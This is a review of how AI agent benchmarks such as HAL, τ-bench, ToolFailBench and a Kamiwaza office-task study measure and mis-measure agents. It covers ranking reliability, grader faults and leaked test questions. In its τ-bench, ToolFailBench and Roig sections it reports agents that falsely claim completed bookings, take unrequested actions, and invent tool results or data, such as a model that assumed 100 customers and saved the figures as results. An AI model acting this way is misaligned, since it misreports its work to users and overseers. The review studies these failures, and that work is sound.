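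When every model runs on the same *t* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/*t* + V(MS)/*s* + V(R)/(*t* × *s*)]

V(S), V(T) and V(ST) don't appear because the effects they measure shift all the models' scores equally. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average over every task and scaffold of the same kind.

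With unlimited tasks, the two terms divided by *t* vanish, which leaves a ceiling of

V(M) / [V(M) + V(MS)/*s*]

For example, suppose V(M) is 1 and V(MS) is 0.5. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks are added. The ceiling rises to 1/1.25, or 0.80, with two scaffolds and to 1/1.125, or 0.89, with four.

Real benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, so suppose also that V(MT) is 0.5 and V(R) is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.77, close to the ceiling of 0.80. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises the reliability only to 0.80, and each model then needs 1,000 runs. Keeping the 50 tasks and adding two more scaffolds raises it to 0.87 with 200 runs per model.

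The calculation is different for someone who wants to rank complete systems, where a system is one model in one scaffold. The scaffold's own quality and its fit with the model now count as part of what is being measured:

[V(M) + V(S) + V(MS)] / [V(M) + V(S) + V(MS) + (V(MT) + V(ST) + V(R))/*t*]

If V(S) and V(ST) are also 0.5, the same 50 tasks rank systems with a reliability of 0.96. Adding tasks shrinks all the error, so reliability can approach 1.

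Hardy and colleagues calculate these variances from pass-or-fail results on the log-odds scale, where a 50% chance of solving a task is 0 and a 73% chance is 1. The same gap in percentage points is larger on this scale when the chances are near 0% or 100%, which affects one of the results below.

### What the leaderboard can rank

| Benchmark | Models | Systems | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
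|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
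| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability for systems is at least 0.935 on every benchmark, while reliability for models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Even unlimited tasks would raise model reliability by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing on Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks. The disagreement between SeeAct and Browser-Use limits model reliability there.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree if both scaffolds ran the same tasks. Agreement is lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852.

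The most direct evidence comes from a joint analysis of all nine benchmarks, which estimates a standard deviation of 0.78 for model effects and 0.79 for scaffold effects. If an average agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, replacing either its model or its scaffold with one that is one standard deviation better than average raises that chance to about 69%. But the scaffold estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74, so scaffolds might matter hardly at all on average or more than twice as much as models. Scaffolds probably differ more than models in which tasks they help with (84% probability), so a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

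The joint analysis also splits the fit between models and scaffolds into a part shared across benchmarks and a part specific to each benchmark. The specific part varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.55 against 0.36 for the shared part. Claude's advantage in Browser-Use on Online Mind2Web is therefore weak evidence that it would have the same advantage on AssistantBench.

Using more benchmarks can make a ranking of models across many kinds of work much more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their variance estimates give about these values if each model runs in one scaffold, and roughly 0.84 for the nine benchmarks if each runs in two. They also project that 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of about 0.71 and would cost $8,144, compared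 with more than $47,000 for the full set.

The joint ranking agreed with four outside benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, better than a simple average of HAL scores did. Its mean rank correlation with them was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the simple average. However, three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically clear on any single benchmark.

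### How much the data can support

The estimates for individual benchmarks depend on V(MS), which researchers can measure only by running the same model in more than one scaffold. Each benchmark had just two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in only one. USACO had 14 systems built from 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The data can hardly show whether a high USACO score comes from the model or from its fit with the scaffold. The USACO figure of 0.375 is therefore close to a guess, because the statistical method's starting assumptions determine much of the split.

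Even where there is more overlap, the intervals are wide. The agreement between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577, although the near-zero rank correlation in the leaderboard's own scores makes the low end more believable. On CORE-Bench Hard the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947, entirely above the one for Online Mind2Web, so scaffolds do seem to matter more on some benchmarks than on others.

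SciCode's high figure is less convincing because every model scored below 10%, and Hardy and colleagues note that the log-odds scale gives higher reliabilities than the ordinary scale when scores are that low. The difference between solving one and three of the 65 problems looks substantial in log-odds, but it could easily reverse in a second run.

Hardy and colleagues' estimate for τ-bench may also partly reflect how much each model benefited from leaked test questions. The three scaffolds they list in their data include an airline scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues discarded after finding test questions in its prompt.

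Hardy and colleagues' numbers for SWE-bench Verified Mini don't match the original leaderboard. They list 24 models and 26 systems, so by their count only two models ran in both scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues reported twelve comparisons on this benchmark, and their full results contain thirteen, because Claude Opus 4 also ran in both. A misprint is unlikely, since Hardy and colleagues also write that most models on this benchmark lack scores in multiple scaffolds.

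One possible explanation is that the later dataset gives the same model different names in different scaffolds. The original results contain 27 systems, close to the 26 in the later data, but only 14 configurations. If one model's two runs count as two models, the method can treat a poor fit with a scaffold as a weakness of the model, and may overstate the reliability for models. In the original results, the rank correlation between the two scaffolds is 0.57 across the 13 configurations run in both, which is consistent with moderate agreement. The published 0.543 may therefore be about right, but it is based on only two overlapping models, which are far too few to establish it.

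Some of the variation that the analysis attributes to fit may come from software faults. In the generalist scaffold, o3 solved none of the 50 SWE-bench tasks and still cost $586, although it solved 46% in SWE-agent. DeepSeek R1 solved none in SWE-agent, where its whole run cost $4, and 6% in the generalist scaffold. Such scores look more like compatibility failures between model and scaffold than poor decisions about what to do next. Kapoor and colleagues describe several possible causes. For example, OpenAI removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on when it released o3 and o4-mini. Agents that hit a provider's usage limit can also fail silently, and the grader then counts the failure as a wrong answer.

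The model behind a given name can change between runs. One provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without renaming it, and another service could switch between more and less compressed copies of a model from one call to the next. HAL also ran most systems only once, and in a single run of 50 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score 7 points higher or lower by luck.

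A well-made benchmark can still have low reliability for models. If the models being compared are nearly equal, V(M) is small and the benchmark is unlikely to rank them reliably. The same tasks might rank a more varied group very well.

### The case for ranking whole systems

A company that buys a coding agent gets the model and the scaffold together. If GPT-5 works well only in SeeAct, it is harder to compare with other models, but a buyer of GPT-5 in SeeAct gets the full benefit. For this buyer, the high reliabilities, from 0.935 to 0.994, are relevant and the low figures for models are not. Hardy and colleagues agree that a scaffold's advantages are part of the result when someone wants to evaluate the complete system. The model figures matter to people who will put the model in a different scaffold, such as a firm building its own agent, or who want to know which developer has the more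 capable model.

Reliability is high partly because the systems differ so much, so it doesn't guarantee that a buyer can pick the best one. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, scores run from 0% to 54%, which makes it easy to separate the top from the bottom. But a buyer would be choosing between the four systems tied for first at 54%. Cost is more useful for telling those apart, since o4-mini at low effort cost $259 and Claude Opus 4.1 cost $1,790, although these totals ignore discounts for repeated text.

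A buyer may need a minimum success rate as well as a good ranking, but Hardy and colleagues find that scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. The estimates also hold only for a fixed system on new tasks of the same kind, so the old ranking may no longer apply if the vendor replaces the scaffold after the purchase.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers further evidence that whole-system rankings are stable. It tests whether a small subset of tasks can rank agents in the same order as the full benchmark, using seven of the HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. The simplest method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%.

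In the hardest test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents in other scaffolds, then ranked agents in a scaffold left out of that choice. The best selection method still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores worsened more, accounting for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test but only 65% when the scaffold was new. Some of the ranking accuracy is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score.

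On Online Mind2Web, the models' rankings in the two scaffolds were almost unrelated. The shorter test still predicted how complete agents would rank on the full benchmark in the same scaffold, with a correlation above 0.90, even when that scaffold hadn't been used to choose the test's tasks.

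## τ-bench: scoring the state of a database instead of the conversation

The rankings of complete agents in the previous section were very stable, but they mean little if the grader didn't check the work. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Sierra released in June 2024, scores what the agent did to a database and ignores almost everything it tells the customer, so fluent text alone should earn very little. Yet *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that on one carefully maintained leaderboard, the grader had never evaluated about half of one scaffold's runs.

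### A customer, a policy and a database

The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. In each, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund or a different flight. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change the company's database, and it has to find out what the customer wants by asking.

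Suppose a customer wants to move a flight to Friday and pay the difference with a particular credit card.

1. The agent asks for the reservation number and looks up the booking.
2. It checks in the policy that this type of ticket allows changes.
3. It searches for Friday flights, quotes a price and asks the customer to confirm.
4. It calls the tool that changes the booking, with the new flight and the card.
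5. The customer has nothing more to ask, so the simulator sends a stop signal, which ends the conversation.
6. The grader carries out the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's database.

An agent that skips step 4 and writes "You're now booked on Friday's flight" may completely satisfy the simulated customer, but it scores zero because the booking hasn't changed. An agent that charges the wrong card also fails, and Kapoor and colleagues saw agents do this in their airline runs. A curt agent can get full marks if it gets the booking right.

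Some tasks do score the agent's words, because the reply must contain a particular piece of information. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. It took all five expected actions and its database matched the reference, but it failed because the grader required "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

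Errors like this are common in the original airline tasks. Princeton's reliability dashboard lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*. For example, some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details or require a cancellation that the policy forbids. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known problems, which have their own page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

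### Success on one attempt and on four

τ-bench also measures consistency, because an airline can't let an agent handle a booking four times and keep the best result. Its measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, that task contributes *p*^*k* to the average. The value of pass^k falls as *k* grows, whereas pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, rises.

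Researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They estimate pass^k as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts gets 3/6, or 0.5, for pass^2 and zero for pass^4.

The table shows three imaginary agents on the same two tasks. All three average 70% on one attempt.

| Chance of solving task A | Chance of solving task B | pass^1 | pass^4 |
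|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 36% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| 100% | 40% | 70% | 51% |

For the agent in the top row, pass^4 is the average of 0.9⁴ (0.656) and 0.5⁴ (0.063). The agent in the bottom row has the highest pass^4 because it never fails task A. A company could give that agent only requests like task A and have its staff handle the rest.

Real models can also rank differently on pass^1 and pass^4. Mazaheri and Mazaheri report that on Sierra's overall leaderboard in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass^1, at 0.70, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had the highest pass^4, at 0.56. Qwen was third on pass^1 but fell 12 points from pass^1 to pass^4, compared with about 18 for the others. Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard* gives matching one-attempt scores of 70.2% for Opus and 68.4% for Qwen, a difference of 1.8 points.

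The leader also changed on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.68 to 0.67 on one attempt, but Opus led by 0.58 to 0.53 on three attempts. In both cases the models were almost tied on one attempt, so the difference in how far their scores fell is more informative than the change of leader.

The scaffold can also affect consistency. An old results table in Sierra's *tau-bench* code repository compares two ways of running GPT-4o on the airline tasks. When the model acted directly, it solved 36.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 14% on all four attempts. When it wrote out its reasoning before each action, it solved 32.5% and 16%. But there are only 50 tasks, so the two-point lead on four attempts is a difference of one task.

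Mazaheri and Mazaheri argue that reasoning improves consistency more than single-attempt success, citing GPT-5.2's retail scores, which rose with reasoning turned on by 14 points for one attempt and 23 points for success on all four attempts (pass^4). But pass^4 can rise more for purely arithmetical reasons. If an agent's chance of success on every task rose from 70% to 84%, pass^4 would rise from 24% to 50%, or 26 points, without any separate improvement in consistency.

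Sierra's older domains are becoming easy. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, GPT-5.1 ranked first on the airline tasks on 20 November 2026, with 80.0%. In March, Sierra had added a harder banking domain, where the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the best score at launch was 25.5% for a single attempt and 9.3% for succeeding on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its four-attempt score would have been only about 2%, so it must solve some tasks almost every time and usually fail the rest.

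Searching is only part of the difficulty, since agents that were given the right documents still passed only about 40% of the banking tasks at launch. Sierra also found that many models took all the expected actions and then took another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement. A judge who read only the conversation might find the extra action helpful, but it leaves the database in the wrong state.

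### How half of one scaffold's runs went ungraded

That leaderboard was HAL, which ran τ-bench's airline tasks in its generalist scaffold and in Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark. The same model could score very differently in the two. In March 2026, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page showed o4-mini at high reasoning effort scoring 56% in Tool-Calling, which tied for first place, and 18% in the generalist scaffold.

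Liu compared the nine models that HAL had run with both scaffolds, on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The generalist scaffold scored 13 points lower overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. This result makes general-purpose scaffolds look much worse at this kind of work.

The real cause was step 5 in the flight example. τ-bench's grader starts only after the simulated customer sends the stop signal or the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human. When the generalist scaffold stops working on the task, it sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with a stop signal. In those cases the grader never started, and HAL stored the run with a score of zero. The grader ran for 98% of the Tool-Calling runs and 51% of the generalist ones.

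Liu didn't need to rerun any agents, because HAL publishes its logs. Liu took the agent's tool calls from each ungraded run, replayed them on a fresh copy of the database, and scored the result by τ-bench's own rule. The generalist scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the overall gap closed. The table gives the results by model, in per cent.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
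|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 37 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 | 10 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 |

(The Tool-Calling column also includes re-graded runs, which changed it by at most 2.5 points.)

The generalist scaffold still trails for seven of the nine models, usually by a few points. Each of its figures is based on 40 to 82 runs, so these small gaps could be due to chance. The scaffolds also have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt, while the generalist agent has to open a file to read it.

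Deciding when to stop is part of orchestration, so the generalist agent arguably deserved to lose marks for leaving before the customer answered. If the customer still wanted another booking changed, the run would also fail Liu's replay, because that change would be missing from the database. The published scoring gave a zero whether or not leaving early had left a change undone.

The corrected score of 0.43 doesn't mean the agent properly helped 43% of the customers. Most of the improvement came from tasks whose reference solution only looks up information. On those tasks, τ-bench passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. This leniency applies to both scaffolds, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. Liu also kept the original answer keys, including the faulty ones.

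The evidence is clearer for tasks that require a change to the database. On these tasks, the generalist scaffold's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passed runs, which HAL had recorded as failures, the agent had made the required change itself.

Liu reported the problem to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026, along with the cost and logging errors described below. The maintainers reproduced all three errors, added notes to the leaderboard dated 5 October, and replied two days later. The airline page now calls the generalist scores a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, but on 3 November the published scores and logs had not changed. Liu recommends printing the share of graded runs beside every score. Seeing "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have made readers suspicious.

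### Points for doing nothing, and leaked tasks

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the rules and refuse, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% they cite for an agent based on GPT-4o.

Repeating the tasks makes this problem worse. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so it should also score about 38% on four attempts. The two GPT-4o agents in Sierra's old table scored 14% and 16%. Checking the database prevents an agent from earning points with a persuasive message, but on these tasks it can't distinguish a justified refusal from silence.

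HAL discarded the Few-Shot airline scaffold because some of the worked examples it gave the model before each task came from the benchmark's own test set. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this by analyzing logs after they had paid for the runs, and they removed the results from the leaderboard on 8 December 2025.

The leak didn't raise every model's score. In the withdrawn data, on the same 41 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few-Shot and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with Few-Shot and 38% with Tool-Calling. We can't tell how much of GPT-4.1's higher Few-Shot score came from leaked answers and how much from having examples at all. Without the log search, the results would have looked as if some models suited a scaffold better than others.

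### The grader's actions in the agent's log

A process measure might solve some of these problems by checking whether an agent looked up the ticket before refusing to change it, but only if the record of what the agent did is accurate. Most of HAL's airline records are inaccurate.

τ-bench keeps a list of every action that changes or reads the database during a run. The grader carries out the reference solution through the same function as the agent, so its actions go on the same list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool call at all, but the record shows the complete correct sequence. A process measure based on these records would give the agent perfect marks for tool use.

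Cutting off the end of each record doesn't fully fix this. When a generalist agent transferred the customer to a human, the grader ran before HAL added the agent's closing message, so the grader's actions are in the middle of the record. To test how much the extra actions matter, Liu replayed the saved lists for tasks with at least two reference actions. The replays reproduced the original score in 70% of the records, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

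The raw logs of what the model wrote don't have this problem, and Liu used them to work out which actions were the agent's. Kapoor and colleagues also analyzed transcripts of the model's calls, so they probably avoided the error. Anyone who counts actions in the saved lists, or trains a model on them, is including some actions that came from the answer key.

### Doubled costs and changed graders

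HAL's cost column had a separate error. When one piece of software called another to reach the model, HAL's tracking tool sometimes recorded the same response twice, and HAL counted both. The reported usage was exactly double the real amount in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu could check, and correct in 46. For example, the airline page lists a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort, but the run cost $74.99.

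This affects some of the costs in the previous section. On SciCode, the costs were correct for all the runs without tools, but about double the true amount for most runs in the other two scaffolds. The $111 for o3 with tools may have been about $56, which is still far more than the $1.74 for o4-mini without them. Liu didn't check the costs for Online Mind2Web, where one setup appeared to cost nine times as much as another. Even if HAL had doubled only the higher figure, that setup would still have cost more than four times as much.

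Scores can also change when a benchmark's developers improve the grader. Liu re-graded saved τ²-bench runs with several versions of the benchmark's software. An announced correction to the banking grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed the results of 77 out of 800 runs and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A ranking such as the one from May 2026 therefore depends on the grading code used at the time.

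One re-grade of runs from τ²-bench's telecom domain gave four files scores that were 59 to 82 points too low. In this domain the simulated customer has tools too, but some runs use a "solo" mode without a simulated customer. The re-grading program identified solo runs by a single agent name, and these four files used a slightly different one. The program therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every action that needed them failed. It printed warnings but still produced scores.

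### Whether reliability estimates inherit the fault

Hardy and colleagues' reliability figures for τ-bench's airline tasks, 0.572 for models and 0.944 for complete systems, are based on HAL's pass-or-fail results, which still record the ungraded runs as failures. The fault therefore probably affects these estimates, though Liu did not test this.

If so, the figure for models is probably too low. Grading every run raised o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 by 20 points each in the generalist scaffold, but GPT-4.1 by only 7. In the published data, these uneven losses look like a poor fit between particular models and the scaffold, which lowers the reliability for models. The table of nine models above also supports this, since the rank correlation between the two scaffolds rises from 0.60 with the published generalist scores to 0.86 when every run is graded. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate,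 but τ-bench may be considerably better at ranking models than 0.572 suggests.

The figure for complete systems might not change much. If the grader skips a similar share of an agent's runs every time, the agent's low score is repeatable. Hardy and colleagues' method can't detect that the grader didn't run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the study behind Princeton's dashboard, ran its agents five times per task instead of reusing HAL's stored scores. Its scores would have the same grading problem only if its scaffold also ended conversations without triggering the grader. The dashboard also scores how similar an agent's actions are across attempts. If that score uses τ-bench's own list of actions, the reference solution would appear in every graded run and make the attempts look more alike than they were.

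## ToolFailBench: whether the answer uses what the tool returned

τ-bench's grader compares databases, so when an agent only looks something up, the score doesn't show whether the agent's reply matched what it found. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tests that step by itself. Each model gets a question and a tool whose result contradicts what the model probably remembers, and the label depends on which value ends up in the answer. Most of the 19 models on the leaderboard used the result once they had called the right tool. They failed far more often before that point, by not making a valid call.

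### The four failure labels

Suppose a user asks what a T-210 toner cartridge costs today. The model learned a price of about 38 euros in training, but the price lookup returns 52.

| Label | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | answers without a valid call to the tool it needs | It writes "38 euros" and looks nothing up. |
| Result-Ignore | calls the tool but doesn't use the result | It looks up the price, receives 52, and still writes "38 euros". |
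| Output-Fabrication | adds details that the tool didn't return | It writes "52 euros, down from 58 last month", though the lookup gave only today's price. |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | calls a tool for a question that needs none | The user asks how a laser printer works, and the agent looks up the price of a T-210 before explaining. |

All four replies can be equally well written. A grader given the correct price would catch the two "38 euros" answers, but it could easily pass the one with the invented price drop.

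### Traps and control tasks

ToolFailBench has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are control tasks that need none. The model can choose from nine mock tools per field, which return preset values.

The tasks that require a tool are traps, in which the tool returns a different value from the one the model is likely to remember. In one example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83, while a model relying on its training data would likely answer about $180. The remembered value is wrong by design, whereas a closed-book guess could earn partial credit on AssistantBench. The trap shows only whether the answer follows the tool, and Soni doesn't claim to know whether the model remembered a wrong value or made it up.

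Each run allows only one round of tool use, after which the model has to write its final answer.

Control tasks offer the same tools but require only common knowledge, such as what a financial term means. The model passes if it answers correctly without calling a tool.

Failure rates could be higher under an ordinary prompt, because the benchmark's instructions make the right behavior very clear. Under the finance prompt, the model must call a tool for any specific value and answer conceptual questions directly. Its stated top priority is never to replace a tool's value with a remembered one. The benchmark also rewards trusting the tool every time, although real tools sometimes return stale or faulty data. The prompt does allow the model to report a strange value and add that it looks wrong.

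### How each run gets its label

Three raters label each run, and the majority decides. One is a simple program that checks whether the agent called a tool and whether the returned value appears in the answer. The other two are language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, which can recognise a correct value even when it is worded differently.

Soni measures agreement among the two judges and the program with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0.77 between the two judges and about 0.65 between each judge and the program. The judges together overruled the program in 8.4% of cases, which raised the models' average score from 71% to 75%.

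The Qwen judge was about 6 points stricter than the GLM judge. It was equally strict with Qwen models and others, so it doesn't seem to favour its own family. But 6 points is more than the gap between fourth and thirteenth place on the leaderboard. All this evidence comes from comparing automated raters with one another, and Soni warns that the judges may share blind spots.

### Most failures came before the tool returned anything

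The table gives results for nine of the 19 models as percentages. In each row, the first four figures cover the 750 tool tasks and add up to 100, apart from rounding. The last two cover the 250 control tasks.

| Model | Clean tool use | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary call | Control correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
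| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
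| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Across all 19 models, the average failure rate on the tool tasks was 25%, and about three-quarters of those failures were Tool-Skips. Models with nearly equal scores could fail in different ways. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini both scored about 79%, but after a valid call, GPT-5.4-Mini ignored the result or invented details in about 8% of cases, compared with about 1% for Qwen3.6-27B. Checking the answer against the tool's output would therefore help a developer using GPT-5.4-Mini more than one using Qwen3.6-27B.

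The judges use the Tool-Skip label when a model answers from memory, but also when it refuses to answer, writes its call as plain text, or calls a different tool from the expected one. Llama-3.1-8B has a Tool-Skip rate of 21% on the questions that needed a tool, even though it called one on 98% of the questions that needed none. In the cases labeled Tool-Skip, it probably tried to call a tool but chose the wrong one or got the format wrong.

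Two small models that Soni left off the leaderboard give the clearest examples of text standing in for tool use. Neither glm-4-9b nor mistral-7b completed a clean tool call on the tool tasks. Several of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. A reader would assume that the tool had supplied them. (In mistral-7b's case, the software that extracts tool calls may have missed some.)

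Models ignored tool results most often in finance. The median rate, by the program's labels alone and excluding the two Llama models, was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. The raters also agreed least in finance, so the program may have mislabelled some faithful answers there.

### Checking the 89-point difference

Soni writes in the abstract that models with similar overall scores fail in different ways, and in the same sentence contrasts Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen2.5-72B, which differ by 89 percentage points on the control tasks. The 89 points are correct (98.0 against 8.9), but their overall scores were not close. The clean tool-use rate was 79.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and 62.6% for Llama-3.1-70B.

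Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B are a better example because their clean rates are similar (62.6% and 65.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals), but they differ by 86 points on the control tasks. However, the Llama model is ten times the size of the Qwen model, so this pair can't support Soni's separate point that models of the same size can behave very differently.

Even for these two models, the headline score doesn't show the difference only because it excludes the control tasks. Over all 1,000 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B would score about 73% and Llama-3.1-70B about 49%.

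Llama-3.1-70B's 8.9% score may also understate how many control questions it knew the answer to, because it called a tool on 78% of them, and each of those runs counts as a failure even if the final explanation was right. It answered another 13% incorrectly without calling a tool. An unnecessary price lookup wastes a little time and money, so it is usually less serious than an invented price, but an unnecessary call would matter more if the tool placed orders.

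Soni attributes the habit of always calling a tool to the Llama-3.1 family. The scaffold might also contribute, since a formatting mismatch made another model's output unusable in the same study.

### Faults that a single label hides

Each ToolFailBench run gets only one label, and the judges look for invented details before they check whether the answer used the result. If the lookup returns 52 euros and the agent writes "38 euros, down from 45 last month", the run may count only as Output-Fabrication, even though the agent also ignored the returned price. The combined rate of ignored results and invented details is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

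In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) allowed several labels per run. They turned the solution steps of competition maths problems into 12,369 small tools, then gave models the tools for each problem, mixed with irrelevant ones in some tests. They reviewed 100 failed runs by hand for each of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B.

One of their labels, observation omission, applies when a model takes two or more reasoning steps in a row without using a tool result it should have used. It appeared in 63 of Qwen's 100 failed runs. Reasoning errors appeared in more than 90, so at least 54 runs had both faults. A system with one label per run would have recorded only one fault in each of those runs.

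This doesn't show that skipping results caused the failures, because Choi and colleagues labelled only failed runs. A model can also solve many of these problems by doing the maths itself. GPT-4o-mini got 83% of the three-step problems right without tools and 82% with exactly the tools it needed. Ignoring a tool may not affect the answer to such problems, whereas it leads to a wrong answer on ToolFailBench's traps.

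### Faithful answers to the wrong question

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, describes faults that ToolFailBench's labels don't cover well. The study is based on a close reading of 900 recorded runs, in which three models each attempted ten kinds of office task 30 times. The tasks come from a benchmark by Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, and involve creating folders, extracting lines from text files, and analysing spreadsheets and databases.

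One task has six questions about a company database. Some questions concern a company that isn't in the database, and the expected answer is 0. In some runs, DeepSeek V3.1 searched for the company, found that it was missing, and used figures from a company with a similar name. The model called the right tool and reported real data, so a check that only looked for the returned values in the answer would pass the response.

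Roig compared this task with a version that added a hint telling the model to inspect the database's structure first and to answer 0 for a missing company. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, over 240 runs of each version. Part of the improvement came from stating the rule about missing companies, which the original task had left out. Without that rule, 0 isn't obviously the right answer, and a human analyst might have asked which company the user meant.

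In these runs, models also acted before checking. On a simpler database task, Granite 4 Small guessed the names of tables and columns instead of looking them up, and succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. When instructed to look them up first, it succeeded in all 30. Its successful runs without that instruction also began with a wrong guess, but the model corrected it after an error message. On a harder task it guessed the region code "SW", which produced a zero instead of an error, and it reported the zero without checking.

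Some models made up their answers. Llama 4 Maverick couldn't get its code to work on a customer file, so it assumed 100 customers with an average age of 35.5 and saved those figures as the result. Granite failed all 30 runs of the same task because it read the file and estimated the figures instead of calculating them.

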